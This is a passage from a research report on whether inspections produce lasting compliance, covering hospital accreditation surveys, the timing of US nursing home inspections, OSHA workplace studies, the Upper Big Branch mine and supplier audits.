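Barnett and colleagues think staff were generally more careful because they knew they were being watched. Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, Harvard Medical School's account of the study, adds that teaching hospitals may have responded more because they have larger staffs and traditionally prepare intensively for accreditation. Hospitals might also put more people on duty, as American nursing homes do during inspections. Arora, an outside researcher interviewed in The Rheumatologist, suggests that checking prescriptions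 before patients go home could prevent medication errors, but she asks whether something other than safe practice explains the result. AcademyHealth points out that the study is observational and covers only Medicare patients.

Miller reports that the improvement, whatever its cause, disappeared soon after the surveyors left. Unannounced surveys had been in place for at least two years by then, yet hospitals still did better during survey weeks than in the weeks around them. According to *Patient mortality drops during inspections* in Becker's Hospital Review, the Joint Commission urged hospitals to find out what they do differently in survey week and do it all year. The study cannot show whether hospitals would have done worse in ordinary weeks if the Commission had kept announcing its dates.

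### Whether the findings conflict

The Danish and American results appear to conflict because the studies made different comparisons. Ehlers and colleagues compared surveys with and without notice, so surveyors were present in both groups. Barnett and colleagues studied only unannounced surveys, comparing weeks when surveyors were present with weeks when they were not. Staff could respond to an auditor's presence whether or not they knew the date in advance.

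This is another possible explanation for the Danish result. If Danish staff took more care once surveyors arrived on the ward, both groups of hospitals would have scored well even if ordinary care was worse. The 96% would then measure only audit-day compliance in both groups. An unannounced survey prevents weeks of preparation, but it cannot stop staff from being more careful while they are watched. Unannounced kitchen inspections presumably have the same problem, although a dirty floor or badly stored food is harder to correct once the inspector is inside.

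The difference in stakes could also explain the results. A Danish hospital that expected its results to stay private and have no consequences would gain little from preparing for a survey, and its staff might not try harder during one. An American hospital that could lose its accreditation has good reason to do both. None of these studies varied the stakes, so we cannot tell how much they matter. It would help to repeat the Danish trial with published results that counted towards accreditation, especially if the new trial included more weak hospitals and tracked patients' outcomes between surveys.

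Evidence on longer-term effects is also mixed. *The effect of external inspections on safety in acute hospitals* (Castro-Avila, Bloor and Thompson, 2019) found that a tougher inspection regime in England did not reduce falls or pressure ulcers. The study used monthly records, which do not depend on an inspector's judgement, but these two harms cover only a small part of hospital care. In several Danish and American studies covered by a systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, hospitals that complied better with accreditation standards had lower death rates. Other studies in the review found no such link. Well-run hospitals may comply better and have lower death rates even if accreditation surveys improve neither.

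Australia has required its public and private hospitals to undergo accreditation at short notice, typically 48 hours, since July 2023, without waiting for stronger evidence. Scanlan and colleagues found little research on the effects and are now studying two hospitals in Queensland. They plan to compare safety records from the 12 months before the first short-notice survey with those from the 6 months after it. This should reveal any sudden change, but they describe no comparison group of hospitals that still get long notice, so it will be hard to tell whether short notice caused the change.

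## American nursing homes: unannounced but predictable inspections

American nursing homes provide some of the best evidence on compliance between audits, because each home must report its staff's working hours for every day of the year from payroll records that the government can audit. Researchers can therefore compare staffing during an inspection with staffing the day before, the day after and six months later, and match the dates with residents' medical assessments and deaths. The rules cover more than staffing, but understaffing is a common explanation for the falls, bed sores and other harm that residents suffer.

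Two research teams have used these records to measure how much staffing rises and falls with the threat of an inspection. One also found that some of the faults inspectors cited stayed corrected for at least two years.

### How the inspections work

Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) pay for most nursing home care. In return, the federal agency that runs both, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), requires inspections, which state agencies carry out. Each home must have an unannounced inspection at least every 15 months, and the average gap across each state's homes may not exceed 12 months.

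A team of up to five inspectors spends about five days in the home. They follow a manual of almost 900 pages, can cite more than 200 kinds of violation, and rate each violation by how widespread and serious it is. Between 2013 and 2019, inspectors found an average of 5.5 violations per inspection.

Inspectors arrive unannounced and work through a long checklist. A home with violations must submit a plan with a date for correcting each one, and inspectors return up to three times to check. If violations remain after six months, the home risks losing its Medicare and Medicaid contracts. CMS can also fine the home or refuse to pay for new patients. It publishes the findings and gives each home one to five stars, with inspection results counting most.

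### How well homes can guess the date

Gandhi and colleagues found that 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. For a home still awaiting its next inspection, the weekly chance of being inspected is close to zero at first, starts to rise sharply after about 35 weeks and eventually reaches roughly 10%.

The chance of an inspection in a given month varies widely across the nine regimes they plotted. At its peak, it is tens of per cent for a nursing home and up to about 30% for a mine, but it seems never to exceed about 2% for a drug or food factory under the FDA. Managers of these factories have little reason to expect an inspector in any particular month, so more visits or larger penalties may matter more there than less predictable timing.

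### Staffing and deaths between visits

Gandhi and colleagues combined nine measures into an index of each home's effort. Seven come from payroll records, such as total hours of care per resident and hours worked at weekends. The other two are the share of residents who are not physically restrained and the share who are not given antipsychotic drugs, which homes sometimes use to keep residents quiet. The index mostly reflects staffing. It is measured in standard deviations of the home's own weekly fluctuations in the middle of the inspection cycle.

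Effort jumps in the week of the inspection, then falls but stays somewhat high for about 20 weeks, while inspectors may still return to check corrections. It is lowest in the middle of the cycle and rises again as the next inspection becomes likely. In states with shorter gaps between inspections it rises sooner, as we would expect if managers were anticipating the next inspection.

The revisits are further evidence that the threat matters. As soon as the last revisit ends, staffing drops below its level in the days before that revisit. If inspections had taught managers that they needed more staff, or had made higher staffing a habit, staffing should not have fallen just when the threat disappeared.

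Outside the inspection week, the changes are small. Effort varies by about 0.15 standard deviations over the cycle, and total care time by only a few minutes per resident per day. Inspectors who visit ten weeks later in the cycle find only about 0.1 fewer violations, so a regulator that relied on its own inspection reports would hardly notice the cycle.

Deaths also vary over the inspection cycle, falling when effort rises. When effort is one standard deviation higher, 5.4% fewer patients die within four weeks. Effort varies by only about 0.15 standard deviations over the cycle, so deaths vary by under 1%, or about 3 per 10,000 patients every four weeks. But more than a million Americans live in nursing homes, so even this small difference adds up to many deaths. Almost all of the difference is among patients in their first 90 days, many of whom are recovering from a hospital stay.

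Gandhi and colleagues tested whether homes were instead admitting healthier patients when an inspection was near. They predicted each patient's survival from information recorded before admission, and the predictions did not change over the inspection cycle. The pattern also held when they followed patients for a year, so staff were not just delaying deaths by a few weeks. An unmeasured difference between patients could still explain part of the result, but it would have to rise and fall with the inspection schedule without affecting age, diagnoses or the other recorded characteristics.

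### What random timing might achieve

No state has inspected nursing homes at truly random times, so Gandhi and colleagues used a model to estimate what would happen. In the model, a home's inspection result depends partly on a stock of recent effort, *s*, which changes each week with that week's effort, *e*:

s(this week) = 0.75 × e(this week) + 0.25 × s(last week)

The researchers estimated from inspection results that this week's effort makes up 75% of the stock, last week's 19%, and all earlier weeks' 6%, though these weights are imprecise, with a standard error of 0.10. Past neglect therefore has little effect on the stock, which gives a home good reason to put off effort until an inspection is likely. Ball and Knoepfle's theory favours random visits in this situation.

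Effort also costs money, and each additional unit costs more than the last. Sudden changes cost extra because the home has to recruit, train or pay overtime. Every week, the home weighs these costs against the chance that an inspector will come that week or soon after. The researchers set the costs so that homes in the model raised their effort over the inspection cycle as real homes do. They then changed the inspection schedule, calculated how the homes would respond, and used the observed link between effort and survival to estimate deaths.

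| Schedule | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information |
|---|---|---|
| Current timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| Same number of visits, same chance every week | 978 | 54.8% |
| Same number of visits, fixed date every 53 weeks | 771 | 56.3% |
| 25% more visits, current timing | 1,112 | 58.9% |
| 25% more visits, same chance every week | 1,225 | 56.8% |

*Estimates from Gandhi and colleagues' model.*

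Random timing would save about 92 more lives a year, a 10% increase, with the same number of inspections. To save as many lives with the current timing, states would have to inspect about 10% more often.

The gain arises because homes respond less to each further increase in the risk of inspection. Suppose a home adds 10 hours of care a week when the weekly chance of a visit is 2%, and 15 hours when it is 4%. If the chance is zero for half the year and 4% for the other half, the home adds an average of 7.5 hours a week, compared with 10 hours if the chance is 2% all year, even though inspectors come just as often. If doubling the risk doubled the response, both schedules would produce the same average. Economists call this diminishing response concave, and the payroll records show it in nursing homes. In the all-or-nothing example at the start of this report, by contrast, spreading a small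 threat evenly could end compliance.

The drawback of random timing is that some homes would go a long time without an inspection, so the regulator would know less about them. Information in the table is the share of the variation in homes' quality that the regulator can account for in an average week. It falls from 56.3% to 54.8%, a relative loss of 2.7%. But 46.7 points of the original figure reflect permanent differences between homes, which the regulator is assumed to know already. Up-to-date inspection results add the remaining 9.6 points, and random timing would remove about a sixth of those. For a regulator that wants to spot homes getting worse, the loss is therefore larger than 2.7% suggests, though still modest.

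The cycles in inspections, staffing and survival are observed, but the 886 lives, the 10% gain and the loss of information all depend on the model. The 95% interval for the current system is 841 to 930 lives, but it seems to reflect only uncertainty about how homes choose their effort. The link between effort and survival is also uncertain, by about 30% either way, so the true range is probably much wider. The estimates have also changed between versions. In February the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Shi works, reported 851 lives and a gain of about 12%.

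In other respects, the estimate of 886 may be too low. It counts only what homes do because they expect a visit, and leaves out the benefits of correcting faults and helping patients avoid bad homes.

Gandhi and colleagues also write that extra inspections save 50% more lives when the timing is unpredictable. But their results for a 25% increase in inspections imply an advantage of only about 9%, since the extra visits save 247 lives with random timing and 226 with current timing.

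A fully random schedule would also conflict with federal law. If each home had a 1 in 53 chance of an inspection each week, about 29% of the gaps between inspections would exceed the legal limit of 15 months, and 14% would exceed two years. States could add some uncertainty within the limit by occasionally returning early. But to keep the average gap at 12 months, a state that returned to one home after 3 months would have to wait the full 15 months before returning to three others. Congress would probably have to relax the limit before states could test random scheduling properly.

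### During the visit and the day after

Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, studied the days around inspections in more than 15,000 homes. They compared each of these days with days one to three months away, adjusting for the home, the season and the day of the week.

The increase in staffing peaked on the day before an inspection ended, when nurses worked 8% more hours than usual and nursing assistants 3.4% more. Total staff hours rose by 5.9%, about a fifth of the normal difference between a weekday and a weekend. Homes mostly did this by giving their own nurses and assistants extra shifts. The day after the inspection ended, hours returned to their usual level or slightly below it.

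Homes also reduced the number of patients in their care. On the peak day, they admitted 9% fewer patients and temporarily discharged 4.3% more. Almost all of these additional patients went to hospital and later returned to the same home. Hospital stays carry risks for frail people, so the inspection may have harmed a few patients. However, the increase was small, at one additional temporary discharge a day for every 100 homes.

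Gandhi and colleagues suggest an innocent explanation for some of the additional staffing, which is that homes may call in people to help the inspectors as they tour the building, interview staff and investigate complaints. This would explain longer hours for administrators better than it would explain transfers to hospital. Chen and Dillender also found larger staffing increases in for-profit homes, homes with poor previous ratings and homes with more local competitors, all of which probably have more to gain from a good result.

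The teams disagree about whether homes know the inspection date in advance. Gandhi and colleagues obtained the start dates through a freedom of information request and found no increase in staffing before inspectors arrived. Chen and Dillender used only the end dates, because a CMS contact told them the start dates were unreliable. They note that vaccinations and temporary discharges peaked earlier than staffing, which could mean some homes prepared before the visit. If some homes are tipped off, they are probably too few to raise average staffing noticeably.

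The two studies use different baselines, so they may also seem to disagree about what happens after an inspection. Chen and Dillender found that staffing returned to normal the next day, whereas Gandhi and colleagues found that it remained high for months. Chen and Dillender's comparison days fall in the weeks before an inspection or during the period of possible revisits, when staffing is already a little higher than in the middle of the cycle. Staffing can therefore return to their baseline and still be above its mid-cycle level.

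### What the ratings are worth

If all homes look better than usual during inspections, their ratings overstate their ordinary quality. The ratings can still rank homes correctly if good homes remain ahead of bad ones.

Chen and Dillender tested this using the distance between patients and highly rated homes. Comparing deaths in homes with high and low ratings could have been misleading, because healthier patients might choose better homes. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, so those who happen to live closer to a highly rated home are more likely to go there, whatever their health. Using 5.6 million admissions, they estimated that entering a home with an above-median inspection rating reduced the risk of death within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of about 15%. The difference lasted for at least a year.

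The ratings are nevertheless a rough guide, explaining only about 10% of the variation in homes' effects on mortality. Among the quarter of homes that added the most staff during inspections, a better rating did not significantly predict survival, which suggests that preparing for the inspector makes the rating less informative. In an earlier study, Olenski and Sacher found almost no correlation between homes' inspection stars and survival, but those stars also reflect complaint investigations, which vary more from home to home.

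A rating that ranks homes fairly well can help a family choose between two of them. It is less suitable for certification, which depends on whether a home meets a minimum standard, because a home may meet that standard during the inspection and fall short the week after.

### Which citations had lasting effects

Chen and Dillender also examined what happened after inspectors cited a home for a particular violation. Only 14 of the about 200 possible types of violation leave evidence in the available records. They compared homes that received one of these 14 citations between 2017 and 2019 with homes that never received the same citation between 2015 and 2021.

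| Subject of the citation | What the rule requires | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | One on duty at least 8 hours a day | Over 40% fewer days in violation |
| Social worker | A qualified full-time one in homes with more than 120 beds | More homes had one |
| Flu and pneumococcal vaccines | Written policies for both | More residents vaccinated |
| Residents' assessments | Updated every 3 months and sent to the state within 7 days | More done on time |
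| Bed sores | "Proper treatment" to prevent and heal them | Signs of a decline |
| Nurse staffing | "Enough nurses" for every resident's well-being | No clear change in nurses' hours |
| Dietary and rehabilitation staff | Sufficient kitchen staff; rehabilitation that residents need | No clear change in hours |
| Restraints, physical and chemical | None unless medically necessary | No clear change in use |
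| Medicines | Pharmacy services and a monthly review by a pharmacist | No clear change in pharmacists' hours |

*Results from Chen and Dillender. Some rows combine two types of citation.*

The improvement in registered nursing is among the clearest evidence of lasting compliance in any of the cases so far. Much of the gain in Kenyan clinics came from one-time purchases, whereas a nursing home must meet this rule every day. The improvement lasted at least eight quarters, and the payroll figures cover days when no inspector was present. The results were much the same when Chen and Dillender left out the two weeks on either side of each inspection. However, homes would have expected about two more inspections during those eight quarters, so the study does not show that they would have kept complying if inspections had stopped.

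Chen and Dillender suggest that citations work better when the rule is precise. Inspectors can easily check whether a registered nurse worked eight hours, so a home that does nothing can expect another citation at the next inspection. They may disagree about whether a home has "enough" nurses, so its manager has less reason to expect another citation. The monthly review of medicines doesn't fit this explanation, because that rule is also precise. But the researchers could measure only pharmacists' total hours, which may not show whether the reviews took place.

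Penalties may matter as well. The records do not show the fine for each citation, so Chen and Dillender used inspectors' ratings of how widespread and severe the violations were, since worse violations bring larger fines. Violations of the rules on registered nurses and social workers were often widespread. Citations for bed sores were relatively severe, which may explain why they seem to have had an effect even though the rule is vague. These patterns cover only 14 types of citation, and nobody assigned the wording or the fines at random, so the rules may differ in other ways. For example, precisely worded rules may be cheaper to follow.

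Cited homes generally improved only on the rule they were cited for breaking. Other aspects of their care hardly changed, nor did compliance at uncited homes within five miles. Citations therefore deterred the homes that received them (specific deterrence), with little sign of deterring others. Lu (2023) warned a Senate committee that homes may neglect whatever the public ratings leave out. Chen and Dillender found little sign that citations caused such neglect, but they could examine only a small part of the checklist.

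A precise checklist item is more likely to produce a lasting change, but the change may be limited to that item. A requirement for "enough nurses" is closer to what residents need, but in its present form it seems to have little effect. A minimum number of nursing hours per resident would be easier to enforce, although some homes might treat the minimum as a target.

### How often inspectors come

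Gandhi and colleagues' model predicts that 25% more inspections would save about 25% more lives. An experiment in another part of long-term care gives some reason to doubt this. Lindeboom, van der Klaauw and Vriend (2016), in *Audit rates and compliance*, studied applications that providers file for care at short notice. Because the care has to start quickly, the approving body checks these applications only afterwards. The researchers varied the share of applications audited and also tested a conditional audit rate instead of a fixed one. Neither change significantly affected the number or quality of applications, and they found no difference between large and small providers.

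*Audit regimes in long-term care* (Lindeboom, van der Klaauw and Vriend, 2020) reports a later experiment in the Dutch care market that varied how strictly the auditor enforced the rules. Stricter enforcement reduced the number of applications, and adding incentives for good performance reduced it further. Together, the experiments suggest that more frequent checks may achieve little unless a bad result has consequences. But they concern paperwork about individual patients, which an auditor can examine at any time. They do not show how a nursing home would respond to more frequent visits that could end its Medicare contract.

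Lin, Lu and Lu (2025) studied American nursing homes whose inspections were overdue. According to a passage in the *Senior Care Policy Brief* (2025) of the Long Term Care Community Coalition, which campaigns for better care, quality declines measurably once the gap between inspections exceeds 15 months, and especially after 24 months. The passage does not give the size of the decline.

This may be compatible with the finding that homes try harder as time passes, because they may do so only while they believe an inspection is becoming more likely. If the usual date passes and nobody comes for another year, managers may conclude that the agency has fallen behind and that the risk is low. Faults that an inspector would have caught also have longer to accumulate. Under a truly random schedule, managers could infer nothing from a long gap about the chance of a visit the next week, so the gap should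 not lead them to reduce their effort, though faults could still accumulate.

Long delays between inspections are common in some places. News From The States reports that auditors in one state found an average gap of 20 months, and that more than a quarter of homes had gone at least two years without an inspection. The state had a pandemic backlog and only 8 inspection teams instead of 12. Part of the appeal of changing the timing of inspections is that an agency in this position cannot easily do more of them.

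McKnight's LTC News' *Up Next for Nursing Home Surveys* (2026) reported in February that federal inspections would take place more often outside normal working hours and that inspection teams would have more consistent staffing. Inspectors who visit on evenings and weekends could see conditions they now often miss. Chen and Dillender's figures imply that nurses at an average home work a total of about 39 fewer hours on a weekend day than on a weekday, compared with an overall daily average of 127. But a home inspected last month would still have little reason to expect another inspection soon.

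## Workplace inspections: how many years the effect lasts

Nursing homes can always expect another inspection, so lasting improvement there may depend as much on the next visit as on the last one. Most American workplaces have much less reason to expect an inspector. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces. Even with help from state agencies, it can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). If that is a yearly figure, the average workplace would wait more than a century between visits. Injury records continue for years after an inspection, so researchers can follow the effect of a single visit for much longer than in the earlier cases.

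### Random inspections in California

Inspectors usually go where there has been an accident or a complaint, which makes the effect of inspections hard to measure. These workplaces have more injuries to begin with, so inspections can look useless or even harmful. But injuries tend to fall after a sudden spike whether or not an inspector visits, which can make inspections look more effective than they are.

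From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that had gone at least two years without an inspection. All belonged to single-site firms with at least 10 employees. The study matched each inspected workplace with one in the same industry and region, using the closest in size if several qualified.

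They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which employees make through their employer's insurance, rather than from the injury logs OSHA requires firms to keep. As Levine (2012) explained to a congressional committee, inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order firms to improve them. Recorded injuries can rise as a result, even if the workplace has become safer. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled in the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few plants millions of dollars for poor records.

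| Outcome | Change after an inspection | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | −9.4% | −16% to −2% |
| Cost of injuries | −26% | −40% to −8% |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

*Results from Levine and colleagues. The published intervals for injuries and costs appear to be in logarithms, and the table gives the equivalent percentages.*

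The inspections did not detectably harm the firms' business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for sales is wide, however, so a loss of several per cent is possible.

Injuries also seem to have stayed lower for at least five years, which was as long as the researchers followed the firms. That is the longest effect of a single visit in any of the cases so far. Fear of a second visit could explain some of this effect, since Cal/OSHA probably returned to dangerous industries more often than the national average suggests. But nursing homes reduced their staffing as soon as the risk of a revisit had passed, whereas the Californian firms seem to have kept most of their improvement for years.

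Levine suggests that firms may have fixed the faults the inspector found, learned from what the inspector told them, or become more aware of safety in general. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) describe a theory similar to the last explanation: a bad inspection surprises managers and makes them pay more attention to all hazards, including some that no rule covers. By contrast, nursing homes cited for breaking a rule generally improved only on that rule. The Californian results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because claims measure harm rather than compliance with particular rules.

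The study falls a little short of being the randomised controlled trial Levine called it. A Department of Labor review rated its causal evidence only "moderate", because the researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn firms to inspect and had to find their own comparison firms. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms on the list, so the comparison group may include a few firms they skipped. The reviewers were still confident that inspections caused at least part of the improvement, because both groups had similar injuries and trends beforehand.

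Like other comparisons of inspected and uninspected firms, the study does not measure general deterrence. It also cannot show whether surprise mattered, because it compares a visit with no visit.

Workers' compensation cost the firms an average of $25,253 a year, so a 26% saving would be worth about $33,000 over five years. Levine also gives a figure of roughly $230,000 per inspection, which includes lost earnings and production. That estimate assumes that every cost of injury falls by the same 26%, which is uncertain, and that the whole effect lasts five years.

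### Earlier studies and better targeting

Levine lists three studies from 1979 to 1991 that found no link between OSHA inspections and injuries, and five later ones that found injuries declined after at least some inspections. None of the eight was randomised. Most of the earlier research also relied on firms' own injury logs, so better record-keeping after an inspection may have hidden a real fall in injuries. The older results are therefore weak evidence that inspections fail, and the later ones are not much stronger evidence that they work.

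*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives more support, using a second set of randomly allocated inspections, this time from a federal OSHA programme. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. The percentage is almost the same as in California, although the regulator and the measure of injury were different. The same three researchers did both studies, so a replication by others would be useful.

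If 2.4 injuries are 9% of the total, each of these workplaces would have had about 27 serious injuries in five years without an inspection. OSHA had evidently chosen a dangerous group, but Johnson and colleagues estimate that it could have averted up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to select the workplaces where an inspection would avert the most. It could have done nearly as well by inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries, which is a simpler rule to apply and defend.

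Those gains come from the firms OSHA inspects. If other firms realize they are unlikely ever to be chosen, they may take less care, and the benefit would be smaller than predicted. Random selection gives every firm some chance of a visit. Pollution regulators face the same choice between random and targeted inspections.

### Repeated inspections

Citations record which rules firms kept breaking, unlike injury claims, which measure harm. *The role of inspection sequence in compliance* (Ko, Mendeloff and Gray, 2010) covers 549,398 OSHA inspections of manufacturing plants between 1972 and 2006. The number of violations fell by 28% to 48% from a plant's first inspection to its second, and much more slowly after that. The pattern was the same in all four periods studied.

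Violations also rose with the time since the last visit, but only by about 15% over five years. Suppose inspectors find 10 violations at a first visit and would find 6 at a second one soon afterwards. If they waited five years longer, they would find about 7, so most of the improvement would remain.

Compliance therefore slowly worsened between OSHA's visits, whereas it improved between inspections of nursing homes and seafood plants. The difference makes sense if managers can infer very little from a long gap about when OSHA's next inspector will come, because nothing then offsets the gradual return of old habits.

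Ko and colleagues conclude that OSHA should give priority to plants it has never inspected and should probably lengthen the two-year minimum between planned visits. However, their figures may overstate the effect of the first inspection, because OSHA has tended to return to plants that had many violations, and some of those plants would have had fewer the next time anyway.

A fall in the total also does not show whether plants stayed in compliance with the rules they had broken. Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, in *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, followed plants for 10 years after inspectors cited them for a serious violation of any of 91 common rules. Relapse appears very rare in OSHA's official categories, which count only 1.5% of violations as repeats and about 0.4% as failures to fix the original fault.

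Those figures are low partly because, for most of the period, OSHA counted a violation as a repeat only if it came within three years of the first. Many later visits were also limited to a single complaint or conducted by safety inspectors, who seldom cited health rules. Mendeloff and colleagues therefore looked at planned inspections of the right type, which usually cover the whole plant. Inspectors cited the median rule again in 7.6% of these visits, and some rules far more often.

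| Rule | Later planned inspections that found the same violation |
|---|---|
| Guards on machines (general rule) | 35.9% |
| Limits on workers' exposure to dust | 30.9% |
| Engineering controls for toxic substances | 29.9% |
| Regular checks that staff lock machines off during repairs | 21.3% |
| Railings on raised platforms | 18.8% |
| Written programme on chemical hazards | 13.4% |
| Clean, dry floors | 11.8% |

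*A selection from the 33 rules for which the rate exceeded 10%, from Mendeloff and colleagues.*

The rates rose somewhat in the first few years, mainly for health rules, and then stayed fairly level for the rest of the decade. So most plants seem to have kept to most rules, and plants did not steadily relapse as memories of the inspection faded. But the researchers did not compare cited plants with plants never cited for the same rule, so they could not tell how much of this compliance the citations caused.

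In the table, inspectors cited missing guards and railings again more often than dirty floors, which fits poorly with the idea that compliance lasts when it depends on equipment rather than habits. One reason is that factories keep changing their machines, and each machine is another chance to leave a guard off. The general rule on guards covers every machine, so the second violation may be unrelated to the first. Missing guards are also easy to see. In an earlier survey, inspectors estimated that they would notice over 80% of machine-guarding violations, compared with 20% to 50% of most other kinds. Low repeat rates for some other rules may only mean that inspectors missed the repeat violations.

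Larger fines for a violation did not make plants less likely to repeat it. For safety rules, plants that had paid more were 20% to 30% more likely to be cited again for the same violation in planned and complaint inspections. Mendeloff and colleagues suspect that inspectors look harder for violations they consider serious. Some types of later inspection found fewer repeat violations at plants whose fines for other violations at the first visit had exceeded about $20,000.

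### Upper Big Branch

Mine inspections can fail to surprise anyone even when the regulator keeps the date secret. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 prohibits advance notice of inspections, as International Coal News reports. On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners (ISHN, *MSHA inspectors failed to follow policy prior to UBB tragedy*, 2012). A subsidiary of Massey Energy ran the mine.

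An investigation by the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal mine regulator, found that the company routinely thwarted the agency's inspections. When inspectors arrived at the mine, staff warned the people working below. In a review of its own conduct, MSHA (2012) explains that this gave foremen time to correct violations before the inspectors reached them. The company also failed to report several injuries. The mine's superintendent, Gary May, admitted conspiring to give advance notice of inspections, falsify the record books and alter the ventilation before inspectors could get underground (Department of Labor).

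The warning needed to come only shortly before the inspectors arrived. Kitchens in Las Vegas corrected many faults with less than an hour and a half's notice, and mines have extra time because inspectors must travel underground before they see anything. An unannounced visit therefore surprises a workplace only if nobody can phone ahead.

Miners at Upper Big Branch could have told the regulator, MSHA, what was happening, but managers had warned them that raising safety concerns would put their jobs at risk. MSHA received no safety complaint from a miner there in the roughly four years before the explosion. By contrast, complaints prompted 31% of OSHA's inspections in the manufacturing plants that Mendeloff and colleagues studied.

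Besides the concealment, MSHA's inspectors had failed to examine parts of the mine, missed accumulations of coal dust and flaws in the ventilation plan, and let Massey delay measures to reduce dust. Safety+Health's *MSHA review describes enforcement mistakes at UBB* reports that the review attributed these failures to budget cuts, inexperienced inspectors and turnover among managers. The review found no evidence that the failures had caused the explosion, but they mean that even an inspection that took the mine by surprise might have missed some hazards.

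The warnings continued after the disaster. Two weeks later, MSHA inspected 57 coal mines and found at least two cases in which miners had given notice of an inspector's arrival. At four other underground mines, it took control of the telephone lines before anyone could use them. After May's plea, the head of MSHA said advance notice was still too common and the penalties seemed too low to deter it.

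### The case for announcing the visit

Clothing, toy and electronics brands require suppliers to follow codes of conduct on matters such as wages, working hours and safety, and send auditors to check. Some of these auditors think keeping the audit date secret does more harm than good. If the supplier knows the date, the managers who can authorise changes will be there and the documents will be ready, so the auditor can spend the day on why faults arise and how to correct them. Victoria's health department made a similar argument for giving hospitals time to prepare.

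Advance notice may also affect how managers see the auditor. For *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) interviewed auditors and brands' supply-chain managers, who said that unannounced audits convey distrust and that factories sometimes refuse to let the auditor in. A brand that gives notice risks being deceived by the supplier, but the researchers argue that suppliers may repay this trust by improving.

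Human Rights Watch reports that suppliers coach workers, keep false records and hide illegally employed children, and that announcing audits in advance makes these tactics more likely.

Hugill and colleagues analyzed 8,677 audits of 4,940 suppliers in 66 countries, most of them in China. One large auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009 and gave suppliers advance notice of 76% of them. From one audit of a supplier to the next, the average number of violations fell from 7.2 to 5.6, or by 22%.

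The improvement was 23% where the previous audit had been announced and 19% where it had not, after adjusting for factors such as whether the later audit was announced. The difference is statistically significant but small, about 0.3 violations per factory. It became less certain when the researchers excluded audits that came unusually soon or late after the previous one.

Suppliers also improved more after announced audits if the best-trained member of the audit team had taken more courses, but training made little difference when audits were unannounced. This supports the idea that suppliers learn from audits, since a well-trained auditor has more to teach and a manager who expected the visit may be more willing to listen. Outside pressure mattered more than training or notice, with suppliers improving more in countries that had a freer press and more campaigning organizations. A typical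 increase in this measure, such as from Vietnam to the Philippines, was associated with an improvement of about 33% instead of 22%.

The brands chose which suppliers to warn, so the comparison is not an experiment. They may have warned suppliers they already trusted, which might have improved more anyway. The study also measured improvement by what auditors wrote down. Suppliers may have learned from one announced audit how to pass the next, and the study had no injury claims or payroll data from ordinary days to check this. Few of the audits were more than about 14 months apart, so the data show little about lasting compliance. Shift's *From Audit to Innovation* (2013), a report on human rights in supply chains, found little evidence that such audits alone had led to sustained improvement in areas like working hours and overtime.

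Short, Toffel and Hugill (2020) separated violations by type in *Improving Working Conditions in Global Supply Chains*, the published version of the study. Announced audits were followed by greater improvement in health and safety but not in child labour. An auditor can teach a manager how to store chemicals safely, but a manager who employs children presumably already knows that it is forbidden and, with notice, can keep them away for the day.

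### Finding faults and correcting them

An auditor who wants to know how a factory normally runs should arrive without warning, speak to workers where managers cannot hear, and check the records for tampering. Helping the factory improve may require managers to admit problems, which they are less likely to do if it leads to a fine or a lost contract. Hugill and colleagues accept that announced audits find fewer violations, and conclude that a programme meant to catch serious offences may need a different design from one meant to improve conditions over time.

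Which kind of visit works better probably depends on why a firm breaks the rules. We would expect the large fall in violations after a plant's first OSHA inspection if many managers had not known about the violations or had not realised they mattered. Advice could help such managers, and surprise may add little. The managers at Upper Big Branch knew enough about their violations to hide them, so more advice probably would not have helped.

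A regulator that cannot tell the two kinds of firm apart could announce a first visit, explain the rules and agree on repairs, then return without notice to check whether the firm had made them. Ideally, a different person would make the second visit, so that managers could speak openly during the first.

Cooperative programmes are hard to evaluate because the firms that join are often the safest already. OSHA reports that members of its Voluntary Protection Programs have injury rates far below their industries' averages. But as Levine points out, firms need a below-average rate to join and stay in, so the figures would look good even if membership achieved nothing. California runs separate enforcement and consultation programmes for dangerous industries. Levine and his colleagues studied only enforcement inspections, so their finding of a 9.4% reduction in injuries does not establish whether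 consultation, where a firm invites an adviser, would have prevented as many.

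## Industrial pollution: auditor incentives, targeting and unwatched days

A surprise visit helps only if the auditor reports what she finds. Much like the peanut plant in Georgia, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. One experiment there changed the auditors' incentives but still gave plants notice of each audit, and pollution fell. Another more than doubled the number of government inspections, and pollution hardly changed.

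### Auditors who worked for the polluter

Gujarat's pollution control board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that the board's inspections were not enough and ordered plants with high pollution potential to also submit a private audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, on dates agreed in advance. The auditor measures air and water pollution and files a report in a standard format.

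The court set rules meant to keep the auditors honest. The board must recertify each audit team every two years, a team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and no audit firm may keep a client for more than three years in a row. An auditor who files false reports can lose its certificate.

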